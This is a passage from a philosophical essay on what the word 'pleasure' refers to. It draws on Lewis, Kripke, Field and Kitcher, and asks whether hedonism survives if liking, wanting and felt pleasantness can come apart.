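The philosopher David Lewis worked out how this could apply to words for mental states. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) starts with a detective telling everyone gathered in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard these names before, but by the end everyone knows what they mean. Let T[*x*, *y*, *z*] be the whole story with blanks in place of the names. If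 Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who make T[*x*, *y*, *z*] true, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identifications follow from the story and the facts, so the listeners don't have to choose to make them.

Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of the same sort. It is made up of platitudes about mental states, such as that toothache is a kind of pain, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. "Pain" names whatever state fits most of these platitudes, since a few may be wrong. Similarly, if the detective has the time slightly wrong and Y really went to the attic at 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but the names still refer to the three people whom it nearly fits. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, allows that nothing may fit our beliefs about colour perfectly, but he won't accept a theory on which colours don't exist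 or nobody can detect them. A theory of pleasure could similarly allow that some pleasures go unnoticed, but not that nobody ever notices one.

A simplified version for "pleasure" has five platitudes. People usually want a pleasure to continue. They tend to return to whatever caused it. Getting what they wanted often causes it, as when a thirsty person drinks water. They can feel it. Babies and dogs have it as well as adults. Suppose a state has to fit at least four of these to count as pleasure.

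Wanting fits the platitudes badly, because drinking the water ends the craving, and few people want a craving to go on. Stored value fits them no better, since a peach lover has a high stored value for peaches even when she is asleep. Liking fits every platitude except the one about feeling, which it fails if some liking is unfelt. Felt pleasantness fits every platitude except the one about babies and dogs, which it fails if it depends on learned concepts. If both conditions hold, liking and felt pleasantness each fit four of the five platitudes.

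Lewis changed his mind about what a word names when several candidates fit it equally well. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) he pointed out that only an arbitrary choice could make the word name one of them. He concluded that it names nothing, because scientists can reasonably hope to find theories that fit only one set of things. Two years later he said the same of the detective's names, in case the story turned out to be equally true of Green, White and Scarlet. But in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he thought it might be better to say that such a word is ambiguous in reference, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. The later view seems better for "pleasure". Nobody designed the word as part of a scientific theory, so the hope of a unique fit is a weaker reason to say that it names nothing.

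The tie also depends on giving every platitude equal weight. Lewis considered whether some platitudes are so essential that a state can't even nearly fit without satisfying them. His example was that nobody believes they are in pain when they aren't, though he left open whether this platitude is essential. If "nobody has a pleasure without feeling it" is essential, then "pleasure" refers to felt pleasantness, because liking can occur unfelt. If "babies enjoy sugar" is essential, the word refers to liking instead. So anyone who uses Lewis's method has to argue about which of our beliefs about pleasure we could give up.

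### Reference by samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a word can refer to something that doesn't fit speakers' beliefs at all. Hacking warns in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same* that their theories were quite different, but they agreed that the things a natural-kind word refers to, rather than a description, specify its meaning. On the causal theory that grew out of this work, someone introduces a word for a particular thing, and later speakers pick it up from earlier ones. The word keeps referring to that thing even if everyone comes to believe something false about it.

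Kripke's best-known case concerns the mathematician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt really proved it and Gödel stole the manuscript. On a simple descriptive theory, people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought was obviously wrong.

On the causal theory, people point to some lumps of metal, and "gold" refers to whatever kind of stuff those lumps are, even if nobody yet knows what that is. "Pleasure" could work the same way, naming whatever kind of state is present in samples such as the cold water, the ripe peach and the hot bath. This makes it hard to show that "pleasure" names nothing. Mallon and colleagues quote William Lycan, who was willing to give up large parts of what people think about beliefs and desires without concluding that we are no longer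 talking about them. Likewise, if some pleasures turn out to be unfelt, a causal theorist can say that we are still talking about pleasure.

But the causal theory creates a problem for hedonists. If speakers can be wrong about almost anything to do with pleasure, they can also be wrong that it is worth having. The theory would then guarantee that pleasure exists but not that it has any of the features that made people value it.

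The theory also has trouble when the samples belong to more than one kind. *Externalism without Essentialism* reports that Kripke considered a sample of gold in which about half the items belonged to one kind and half to another. He thought people might have said there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word.

Something like this happened with jade. According to the blog post *Contra to Putnams Twin Earth* (2009), which draws on Joseph LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, the Chinese had long prized one mineral, nephrite. Near the end of the eighteenth century, a large shipment of a similar stone, jadeite, reached China. Its composition was unrelated, and people could tell the difference by feel. They called it "new jade" and began to call nephrite "old jade". In time both stones counted as jade. If "jade" had simply named the kind behind the old samples, the buyers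 should have said that the new stone wasn't jade. They could have said so, but it is hard to see what mistake they made by deciding otherwise, so the old use of the word seems to have left the matter open.

Jade is a good model for variety splitting, because each stone is one mineral or the other. If the pleasures of music and of quenching thirst turned out to be different kinds of state, people could call them "music pleasure" and "thirst pleasure". Component splitting is harder. Every clear case of pleasure contains both liking and felt pleasantness, so nobody can sort the cases into two groups. If every nugget people had ever called gold had been electrum, a natural alloy of gold and silver, and a chemist then separated the two metals, pointing at the nuggets again wouldn't show which metal the word had named.

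A word's history can't always settle what it refers to now. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but people now use it for the island, and we think that is what it refers to. If scientists and all their readers spent long enough using "pleasure" only for liking, the word could come to refer to liking, whatever it once referred to.

### Partial reference

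Mass in physics is a better comparison than jade, because the two things the word could refer to are properties of the same object. Thomas Kuhn and others argued that words like "mass" change their reference in a scientific revolution, which makes it hard to say that Einstein corrected Newton rather than changed the subject. Philosophers who wanted to resist this hoped that the reference had stayed the same. As Raatikainen explains, two theories can be compared if their words refer to the same things, even if the words differ in meaning.

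But relativity has two properties that might be what Newton called mass. Rest mass, *m*₀, is the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass, *m*, increases with speed:

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. Newtonians believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass but not of rest mass. They also believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass.

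In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newtonians were referring to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true whichever candidate the word is taken to refer to, false if it is false whichever candidate is chosen, and otherwise neither. So "this body's mass is more than 0.5 kg" is true of the fast-moving body above, "its mass is more than 2 kg" is false, and "its mass is exactly 1 kg" is neither. Newtonians could therefore say many true things about mass without knowing that the word was indeterminate.

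Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that a word's reference can vary from one occasion to the next. His example is the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Priestley made oxygen but called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that has lost its phlogiston. There is no phlogiston, so nothing fits that description. But when Priestley reported that his chest felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he was plainly talking about the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen. Kitcher held that the phrase referred to oxygen on that occasion, and to nothing when Priestley was using his theory to explain what the gas was. Lewis thought it indeterminate whether the phrase refers to oxygen or to nothing.

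Kitcher's approach works well for ordinary talk about pleasure. When a wine taster says that a glass gave her pleasure, she probably means what she felt. When a neuroscientist writes about a rat's pleasure in sugar, he probably means the liking reaction. Both can be right. But the approach makes it easy to argue badly. Someone might reason that the taster's pleasure was good, so pleasure is good, and the rat had pleasure, so the rat had something good. If the word has changed its reference, the conclusion doesn't follow. It is also unclear what "pleasure" refers to in "all and only pleasures are good", because that sentence isn't about any particular occasion, so two hedonists could accept it and hold different theories.

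### Why hedonism can't be true of two candidates

Field's rule has a stronger consequence when "pleasure" partially refers to both liking and felt pleasantness and "good" refers to just one property. In that case, "All and only pleasures are good" can't be true if liking and felt pleasantness ever occur apart. The sentence is true on the liking candidate only if the states that involve liking are exactly the intrinsically good states, and the same holds for felt pleasantness. Field's rule requires the sentence to be true on both candidates, so exactly the same states would have to involve liking and felt pleasantness.

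The sentence "all and only pleasures are good" may be neither true nor false. If *G* is the same set as *L*, the sentence is true on one candidate and false on the other, so by Field's rule it is neither. A hedonist could therefore be right that liking is the only good and still fail to say anything true with this sentence, unless she said which component she meant. If *G* matches neither set, for instance because friendship is good in itself, the sentence is false.

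Each half of the sentence can still be true by itself. "All pleasures are good" is true on both candidates if *G* contains everything in *L* and everything in *F*. Unfelt liking would then be good, and so would felt pleasantness without liking. "Only pleasures are good" is true on both if everything in *G* is in both *L* and *F*, so that nothing is good unless it involves liking and felt pleasantness together. These two conditions can't both hold if *L* and *F* differ. The same argument applies to "suffering" and "bad".

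How much it matters if valence is several properties depends on which of them "pleasure" could plausibly refer to. Wanting clearly separates from liking, but it is a poor fit for the word. Liking and felt pleasantness fit much better, but the evidence that they separate is weaker. Hedonists usually say that pleasure is good by its nature, wherever it occurs. They would therefore have to say which of the two they mean if the two could occur apart, even if they never do in the creatures we know about.

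Hedonists can avoid this problem by denying that "good" has a fixed reference. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is false if "mass" refers to rest mass, because physicists use "momentum" for *m*₀*v*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). But if "momentum" could also refer to *m*₀*v*, we could pair that with rest mass and the usual momentum with relativistic mass, and the sentence would be true on both pairings. Similarly, "good" might refer to either of two properties, one had by exactly the states in *L* and the other by exactly the states in *F*. If we always change the references of "pleasure" and "good" together, "all and only pleasures are good" is true on both pairings.

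Lewis's method allows for this, because it can define several words at once by the part each plays in a single story. If one story defined both "pleasure" and "good", two different pairs of properties might fit it equally well. Some philosophers also think that "good" refers the way "gold" does. Mallon and colleagues cite Robert Adams and Richard Boyd, who applied the causal theory of reference to moral words. On that view, "good" could have more than one candidate referent.

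Tying what "good" refers to to what "pleasure" refers to is a problem because people use "good" for too many other things. Someone who says that knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it, seems to understand the word. If the reference of "good" had to change with that of "pleasure", she would be wrong as a matter of language, and hedonists would have won without an argument. The view also leaves a hedonist unable to give advice. Suppose she can give a patient either felt pleasantness without liking or liking without feeling. She can truly say that the patient should get what is good, but each option is good on one pairing of referents for "good" and "pleasure" and not on the other.

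### Broi's proposal

More research might show that there is only one serious candidate for what "pleasure" refers to, which is part of the appeal of Broi's proposal to study pleasure as a natural kind. He thinks philosophers have relied too much on introspection, which can't show how an experience might have been different. For example, the pleasure of eating a peach could presumably occur without the taste if it is a separate feeling but not if it is a dimension of the taste, and nobody can tell which it is by attending to the experience. Broi would add evidence about what pleasure does for survival, how the brain produces it and how people make decisions, along with more careful ways of collecting reports of experience.

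Broi doesn't expect his approach to let scientists decide what counts as pleasure, as they now largely do for water. The everyday idea of pleasure is subtle and matters to ethics, so philosophers would still have work to do. He accepts that his approach rules out the view of Ivar Labukt, who thinks that what unites pleasures is a kind of goodness that isn't a natural property. No study of nature could find such a property. But Broi thinks few philosophers will mind. Most accept that two experiences can't differ in value without differing in some natural respect, and he thinks that is enough for the approach to get started.

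The approach could settle whether one mechanism underlies the ordinary signs of pleasure. If one did, it would be a natural referent for "pleasure" on the causal theory, and it could break a tie on Lewis's theory. The finding that one brain network responds to very different rewards can't settle this, because it bears on variety splitting. Music and food could activate the same brain areas even if liking and wanting, or liking and feeling, were separate processes within those areas.

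Broi does not think science alone can settle whether there are unconscious pleasures. Even if researchers showed that the process behind ordinary pleasure sometimes runs without any feeling, we would still have to decide how far to revise the everyday idea that pleasures are conscious, partly by considering whether an unfelt pleasure could be good for anyone. If pleasure turned out not to be a natural kind, Broi suggests looking for nearby kinds that overlap with it and explain why it seemed to be one. Another response would be to stop talking about pleasure altogether. But failing to find a single kind wouldn't by itself show that "pleasure" refers to nothing, since people say true things about jade, which isn't a single kind of mineral.

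### Can a theory of reference carry this much weight?

Mallon and colleagues think philosophers shouldn't draw conclusions like these from theories of reference. They describe a common pattern of argument in which a philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that some word does or doesn't refer, and draws a conclusion about the world. For example, some philosophers argue that "belief" gets its reference from everyday psychology, that everyday psychology is badly wrong, and that there are therefore no beliefs. Someone who prefers the causal theory can accept that everyday psychology is badly wrong and still say that there are beliefs. The same disagreement could easily arise over pleasure.

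They object that philosophers choose between theories of reference by consulting intuitions about cases like Gödel and Schmidt, and that people's intuitions differ. In 2004 the same four researchers gave stories modelled on the Gödel case to American students and to Hong Kong students who were fluent in English. As Kripke expected, most of the Americans said that a speaker who uses "Gödel" is talking about the man who stole the proof. Most of the Hong Kong students said that the speaker is talking about the man who discovered it. Large minorities in each group disagreed with the majority, including 45% of the Americans on one story.

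A philosopher could reply that what the word refers to depends on the speaker's intuitions. Then one person could truly say "beliefs exist" while another truly said "beliefs don't exist", just as someone in New York can truly say "it's noon" while someone in Paris truly denies it. But intuitions vary even among people who share a language and a culture, and most of us don't know which intuitions we would have about every relevant case. We would therefore often be unable to tell whether two people disagreed, which Mallon and colleagues regard as absurd.

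Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, replied that the Gödel experiments don't really test the descriptive theory against the causal one, and that doing so would take quite different data. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answered that most of the criticisms missed their point. The experiments tested names of people, and the researchers say that words for natural kinds need separate study, so people may not react to "pleasure" as they do to "Gödel". But the objection is still a good reason not to rest a theory of value on a contested theory of reference.

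Most of the result about hedonism holds without Field's theory. A hedonist still has to choose one set of states, because the set of good states can't be identical to two different sets, whatever "pleasure" refers to. Field's theory is needed to show that the sentence "all and only pleasures are good" isn't true as it stands.

### What the word refers to and what hedonists should use it for

So a hedonist needs to distinguish what "pleasure" does refer to, given how people have used it, from what hedonists should use it to refer to, which depends on which property, if any, makes experiences good. A merchant in 1800 who had promised a customer jade might have needed to know whether jadeite would do. But a customer who wanted a tough stone for carving could test how tough it was, and the history of the word "jade" wouldn't help.

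Suppose linguists proved that the English word "pleasure" had always referred to wanting. That would give nobody a reason to value an addict's cravings. Hedonists should say that they had picked the wrong word and find another. If hedonists agreed to use "pleasure" only for liking, their agreement wouldn't make liking good either. Someone could reasonably choose a definition to suit a purpose, and Taylor and Vickers (2015), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, argue that whether to keep a fragmented concept's several meanings or drop the concept depends on the discussion at hand. But a hedonist's purpose is to say what is good, so she has to defend her definition with arguments about value.

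What "pleasure" refers to still matters, because hedonists rely on the ordinary conviction that experiences like the walker's are good. If a hedonist uses the word for something those experiences lacked, this conviction no longer supports her theory. And if she changes the word's meaning whenever someone finds a counterexample, she is replacing her theory each time and keeping only its name.

### Three tests

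Any account of what "pleasure" and "suffering" should refer to has to preserve the clear cases, counting the walker's first mouthful of water as a pleasure and toothache and grief as suffering. We can accept some surprises in borderline cases, as Lewis accepted imperfect fits for colour words. But someone who concludes that toothache was never suffering is almost certainly using the word to mean something else.

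An account of what "pleasure" refers to has to explain why the referent matters. If a certain group of neurons fired above a certain rate in all and only the clear cases of pleasure, "pleasure" could name that firing rate, and doctors might find the definition useful. But "because those neurons were firing quickly" doesn't seem to explain why a drink of water was worth having, in the way that "because it was pleasant" does. A hedonist who picks the firing rate, or any component of valence, has to say what is good about it without appealing to the word "pleasure".

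Finally, an account of what "pleasure" and "suffering" refer to has to cover the addict who craves without enjoyment, the rat that enjoys sugar but won't seek it, the drinker influenced by a smile she never saw, and the two parachutists with the same pounding hearts. For each case, it has to say whether the word applies and whether anything in the case is good or bad. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether the drinker had a pleasure still has to say whether it would be worth arranging for other people to have reactions like the drinker's.

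## Choosing one component as pleasure

The simplest response to component splitting is to pick one component and call it pleasure. The argument is usually that hedonists needed "pleasure" to refer to a single property that makes experiences good and comes in amounts, and that only one component, perhaps liking, is such a property. So "pleasure" should refer to that component. People often correct their terms in this way. A doctor who used to tell patients to lose weight might decide that she should have said "fat", because losing muscle did them no good.

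The doctor can make that correction because she has seen patients who lost mostly fat and patients who lost mostly muscle. The components of ordinary pleasures occur together, so a hedonist who wants to know which one makes pleasures good has to think about cases where they occur separately. Here is who has a pleasure in each of the four test cases, depending on what "pleasure" refers to. We still assume that the drinker's unnoticed smile made her like the drink more without changing how she felt.

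| If "pleasure" refers to | Addict who gets no enjoyment | Rat without dopamine, tasting sugar | Drinker and the hidden smile | Two parachutists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liking, felt or not | no | yes | yes | the confident one |
| liking, but only when felt | no | only if the rat feels it | no | the confident one |
| wanting, as neuroscientists measure it | yes | no | yes | the confident one, if she wants more |
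| evaluation | no | yes | yes | the confident one |
| constructed feeling | no | no, if it takes learned concepts | no | the confident one |

All five options can give the right answer about the parachutists, and the addict has a pleasure only if "pleasure" refers to wanting. The options differ mostly on the rat and the drinker.

### Does liking have to be felt?

Liking is the natural first choice because it is closest to what people mean by enjoyment. The drinker is the difficult case, because counting her unfelt liking as a pleasure implies that something good happened to her even though her afternoon felt exactly as it would have without it.

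People can feel a pleasure without noticing it. In *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, Brax (2009) points out that enjoying something tends to make people attend to the thing rather than to their enjoyment. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never given his sense of smell a thought. When he lost it, life lost much of its savour. Bramble thinks that people have hundreds of these small pleasures at any moment, from the rustle of leaves to a patch of sun on the arm. The patient missed his unnoticed pleasures because they had been part of what his days were like. The drinker's pleasure is assumed to be unfelt, so the drinker would have nothing to miss.

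So hedonists can require that pleasures be felt without requiring that anyone notice them. Sacks's patient, for example, learned what he had been feeling only when he lost it. This distinction is hard to apply, because neither someone with an unnoticed pleasure nor someone with an unfelt liking reaction will report any pleasure.

Some philosophers would say that hedonists should not make this requirement. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire*, which draws on Carruthers, says that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the reward signals that the gut sends to deep parts of the brain when it receives sugar or fat. But if those signals are pleasures, all pleasures are good, and the signals continue during dreamless sleep, then a hospital could make its sleeping patients' nights better by running sugar into their stomachs through a tube. Few people would believe this without an argument. The ordinary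 belief that pleasure is good doesn't support it, because people formed that belief by thinking about pleasures they felt. *Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) makes a similar point about Berridge's work: if liking can occur without anyone experiencing it, it may not be the kind of pleasure that philosophers care most about. Pallies suspects that "wanting" and "liking" are pieces of brain machinery, and that nobody yet knows exactly how they relate to the desires and pleasures of a whole person.

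Brax describes a possible defence of unfelt liking. We identify the brain process by how it feels when it runs in full, but the process may be more basic than the feeling, and it might also run below the threshold of consciousness. He thinks whether to call the unfelt process pleasure then depends on what we are interested in. A neuroscientist studying rewards has good reason to use one word for both the felt and the unfelt process, but a hedonist is interested in what is worth having, and the sleeping patients give her good reason to use different words.

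But once a hedonist requires feeling, it isn't clear that she has chosen liking. If unfelt liking is worth nothing and felt liking is worth a lot, the feeling seems to make the difference. Suppose a brain injury destroyed a woman's liking system, but some other process made drinking water feel to her exactly as the first mouthful felt to the thirsty walker. A hedonist who sticks to liking has to say that the injured woman gets nothing good from drinking. If the hedonist thinks the woman's drink is just as good as the walker's, she has chosen felt pleasantness, and liking is only its usual cause. She could require both liking and feeling, but then she is no longer choosing one component.

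### Wanting, and which desires count

Hardly anyone would use "pleasure" for the wanting that neuroscientists measure in rats. Pallies adapts a case of Parfit's to show why. An addict has an unlimited supply of a drug, which a device on his wrist releases into his blood when he presses a button. He gets no pleasure from taking the drug or thinking about it. Every so often he has an urge and presses the button, and the urge goes away, so he never feels frustrated. He doesn't seem any better off than someone with neither the urges nor the drug. A hedonist who identified pleasure with wanting would have to say that the urges themselves are good, and that stronger urges are better.

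*The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2007), the best-known attempt to explain pleasure through desire, uses a different notion of wanting. To desire something, in this sense, is just to favour it, to give it a mental "thumbs up". You can favour something you already have, or something that happened last year. On this account, a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it favours that very sensation, at the time, for its own sake.

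This gives the right result about the original addict. He craves a drug he doesn't have yet, and when he gets it he has no sensation he favours for its own sake. Heathwood says that desire can occur without pleasure. His account could also cover the rat without dopamine, which might favour the taste of sugar while doing nothing to get more. So what Heathwood calls desire seems closer to Berridge's "liking" than to his "wanting", although Heathwood distinguishes desire from liking because, he says, you can only like what you believe to be the case.

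The craving objection returns if the urge is for a sensation. An addict might crave the prick of the needle for its own sake, and go on craving it while he feels it, without enjoying it. The sensation seems to meet Heathwood's conditions for pleasure. In later work on well-being, Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attractions affect how well someone's life goes. Applying this distinction to his theory of pleasure would rule out the prick of the needle. But as Pallies reports, Heathwood explains genuine attraction as finding something appealing, being enthusiastic about it, and tending to view it "with pleasure or gusto". Using "pleasure" here would make a definition of pleasure circular, and Pallies thinks the other states on the list are often pleasant too. Where they aren't, as when gusto is just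 a strong urge, he denies that satisfying them does anyone any good. Heathwood could reply that genuine attraction is a basic notion that needs no definition, since he already treats desire that way. But then it is hard to tell whether he has explained pleasure by desire or has used another word for enjoying things.

Other objections are less damaging. Someone may enjoy the scent of flowers without wanting to linger. This is a problem for Richard Brandt, who held that a pleasant experience makes a person want it to continue, but not for Heathwood, who requires only that the person favour the scent at the time. Brax objects that we can want an experience for its own sake because it is interesting, even if it isn't pleasant. Heathwood thinks that the interest makes it pleasant, but Brax replies that only someone who already accepted the theory would say so. Brax also thinks that babies and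 most animals can't have the complicated attitudes the theory requires. Heathwood says they can, but he doesn't explain what desire is, so it is difficult to know who is right. Bramble argues that some pleasures, such as those of orgasm, include no neutral sensation for the desire to be about.

### Pallies and Dietz's dilemma

Many attitudinal theorists hold that pleasures have no feeling in common. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz use "attraction" for whichever attitude a theorist thinks makes an experience a pleasure. They ask whether attraction always comes with some particular feeling, and they think either answer causes trouble for attitudinal theorists.

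Suppose pleasure is attraction and suffering is aversion, whether or not they are felt. For simplicity, suppose also that being attracted to something is just being disposed to try to continue it, and being averse to something is being disposed to end it. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park, riding rollercoasters, eating good food and joking with her friends. Twin Amy has a day that feels exactly the same at every moment. Since these dispositions don't have to come with any feeling, Twin Amy could be disposed to end everything that Amy is disposed to continue. It would follow that Twin Amy has a miserable day, although it feels exactly like Amy's.

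Pallies and Dietz then reverse the example. Bob loses his job, walks home in freezing rain and breaks a toe. His girlfriend leaves him, and he cries himself to sleep. If the attitude and the feeling are separable, Twin Bob could have a day that feels exactly the same, including the thoughts about being a fraud, and find it extremely pleasant. They write that this "strains the concept of pleasure to the breaking point". Guy Kahane calls such a reversal hedonic inversion.

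An attitudinal theorist might say that Twin Amy's dispositions would change her thoughts, so that she would imagine her trip home instead of looking for the shortest queue. But this only makes inversion unlikely. Another possible reply is that people with different tastes are already hedonic inverts, since a beer lover and a beer hater may have the same taste in their mouths. Pallies and Dietz answer that the taste isn't the whole experience, because the beer hater probably also feels disgust. A third possible reply appeals to Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, so any attitude could occur with any feeling. That works only if pleasure and feeling are distinct, which is what the two sides disagree about.

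Suppose instead that attraction always comes with a feeling of attraction. Inversion is then impossible, because Amy and Twin Amy would feel different. But every pleasure on Parfit's list must then involve a feeling of attraction, and attitudinal theorists usually reject felt-quality theories because they can't find a feeling common to those pleasures. Pallies and Dietz find it no easier to detect a common feeling of attraction in a rollercoaster ride, a meal and a joke than to detect a common feeling of pleasure. Attitudinal theorists could say that there are several unlike feelings of attraction, such as enthusiasm and yearning, but felt-quality theorists could then say the same about feelings of pleasure.

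They also consider a compromise on which either the feeling of attraction or a disposition is enough for pleasure. On this view, Twin Amy must be enjoying herself if she has the feeling. But Amy's friend Cara may be having just as good a day without that feeling, in which case Twin Cara could be miserable while feeling exactly as Cara does.

Pallies and Dietz doubt that the heterogeneity problem is decisive against anyone, so they don't conclude that attitudinal theories are false. On their view, an attitudinal theorist could accept a feeling of attraction and its consequences, but she would lose what many regard as the main reason for preferring her theory to a felt-quality theory. Brax argued similarly in 2009 that if the desire is a disposition, it is an unreliable sign of pleasure, and if it is an experience, the theory becomes a version of the view it was meant to replace.

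The same question arises about the liking reaction. If it can occur without feeling, as Berridge thinks, then liking can vary while experience stays the same. The drinker would be a mild real case of this. An extreme case would be a Twin Bob whose brain's liking system ran at full strength while he cried himself to sleep. A scientist could insist that Twin Bob was having pleasures, just as a thermometer can show that a room is warm when everyone in it feels cold. But Twin Bob would have all of Bob's reasons for wanting the day to end. Anyone who thinks that Bob's day was bad for him because of what he felt should think the same about Twin Bob's. This seems a good reason for hedonists to use "pleasure" and "suffering" only for things that people feel.

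The premise that hedonic inversion is impossible rests on an intuition, so an attitudinal theorist can reject it. Rejecting it would be odd for a hedonist, however, because part of hedonism's appeal is the idea that how good a life is depends on what it is like to live it.

### Is a representation of goodness good?

If Carruthers is right that liking something is the same as representing it as good, choosing evaluation and choosing liking give the same answers in all four cases. He accepts unconscious valence, so his answers about the drinker and the sleeping patients would also be the same. The choices differ in how a hedonist can explain why pleasure is good.

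A representation of something good doesn't have to be good itself. When the thirsty walker enjoys the water, her state represents the water as good. She does need water, so it's natural to think that the water is the good thing and her pleasure is a sign of it. Now suppose she drinks something with a sweetener that provides no energy. Her enjoyment represents the drink as more useful to her body than it is. A hedonist wants to say that this enjoyment is still good, and no worse than the enjoyment of real sugar. The hedonist can't explain this by saying that the enjoyment represents something good, because in this case it mostly doesn't.

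Pallies is inclined to think that pleasures also represent themselves, though he calls the proposal highly speculative. On this view, someone who enjoys a drink also takes pleasure in her own enjoyment. But a representation can be false about itself, as when a badly printed menu describes itself as beautifully printed. A hedonist might plausibly reply that the representation is good because of how it feels, but then she is relying on the feeling and not on what is represented.

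Evaluation, in the ordinary sense of judging something to be good, is an even weaker candidate. Pallies describes a woman called Eva, whose parents always told her that walking through the park was better than walking through the city. As an adult she believes that her walks through the park are good, values them and sees them as good for her. But she doesn't enjoy them, look forward to them or feel pleased afterwards. Over the years she loses these beliefs and forgets that she ever had them. She doesn't seem to have lost anything, whereas a painter who stopped enjoying painting would have.

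Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* describes a parallel on the negative side, the work of Paul Brand, who spent years making artificial warning systems for people whose leprosy had left them unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. Pressure sensors in his gloves and socks signalled when the wearer was doing something harmful, but patients carried on anyway. The signal represented something bad, yet nobody would say that a patient suffered every time the sensors responded. Carruthers could reply that the signal wasn't valence, since valence guides choice and this signal didn't. Brand's team also tried a system that responded to danger by causing pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to be both felt and motivating to protect anyone. That may be true, but we can't tell from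 what makes a warning work whether pain is bad because of the feeling, the motivation or both.

### Constructed feeling and felt pleasantness

A hedonist who chooses the constructed component avoids the problems about unfelt pleasures, because this component is a feeling. She also stays close to what people report. But her view has trouble with creatures that haven't learned the relevant concepts. If pleasantness is partly made of learned concepts, a newborn doesn't enjoy its first taste of sugar and doesn't suffer from colic. The hedonist would then have no reason to soothe the baby except the effects on its parents and on its later life. Most people would conclude that she had chosen the wrong component.

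Bramble also thinks it plausible that we acquire the ideas of good and bad through contact with good and bad things, and that pleasure and pain are the most obvious examples. If so, we must be able to have pleasures before we have those ideas. A constructionist can reply that pleasantness depends on other concepts, such as "tired" or "refreshing", but she would still have to explain why a hungry baby's crying seems so obviously to express a bad feeling.

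It would be better to use "pleasure" for felt pleasantness and leave open how much learned concepts contribute to it. Even Barrett thinks that a simple affect, varying from unpleasant to pleasant, underlies people's constructed emotions. On this definition, the parachutists differ because one jump feels good and the other feels terrible, whatever part their beliefs played. The drinker has no pleasure, and whether the rat does depends on whether it feels anything. We don't know whether the rat feels anything, but that is a gap in our knowledge of rats and doesn't show that the word is unclear.

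The main objection to this choice is that it's hard to see why a feeling should be good in itself. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* (2021), also by Pallies, gives the example of eating chocolate. If that experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, any experience that feels the same is a pleasure too. But we can seemingly imagine someone who has the experience and is utterly indifferent to it, and it would be strange to insist that she is better off for having it. David Sobel compares the idea to saying that everyone has more reason to eat chocolate ice cream than strawberry, whichever they prefer, because chocolate is a better flavour.

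Bramble replies that when he wishes he could enjoy asparagus, he wants the experience his friends are having, not a new attitude to the taste he gets now. He also asks us to imagine a being that can't experience friendship, love or learning but has many experiences of blue, and likes them as much as we like ours. It seems unfortunate compared with us, which suggests that liking isn't what makes experiences valuable. The asparagus example is persuasive, but the blue example is less so, because anyone who thinks friendship and learning are good in themselves will also think the being is missing something, regardless of how they feel.

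In the 2021 paper, Pallies proposes a compromise: pleasures are the experiences that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel. On this view, nobody could be completely indifferent to a pleasure. But this no longer identifies pleasure with one component, since it requires both a feeling and a disposition.

### Can we see which component is good?

Some hedonists think that we don't need an argument to identify the right component, because we are directly aware of it. Rawlette believes that people observe the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain whenever they have them. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in conscious experience, such as colours, sounds and smells. The scientist can describe two of these qualities only by calling one "good" or "positive" and the other "bad" or "negative". She concludes that being intrinsically good just means having the first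 quality, and being intrinsically bad the second. Neil Sinhababu has also argued that we can know by introspection that pleasure is good. If they are right, "pleasure" should refer to whatever we observe to be good, which excludes unfelt liking and stored value because nobody can observe them in this way.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, grants for the sake of argument that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we are directly acquainted with it. He argues that we still wouldn't be acquainted with its goodness. On one view of ethics, goodness is a property beyond the natural world, which covers everything about how things are, including how they feel. If so, acquaintance with a feeling tells you only about the natural world. Suppose eating bricks had this extra property and pleasure didn't. Your experiences, and your conviction that pleasure is good, would be exactly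 the same, so they can't be evidence that pleasure has the property.

On the other view, goodness is itself some natural property. Then acquaintance with pleasantness might be acquaintance with goodness, but you couldn't learn this from the acquaintance alone. Carlsmith says you would have to work out how the word "good" gets its reference, and then investigate which property fits. Someone could look at a lump of gold and still need to learn what "gold" means.

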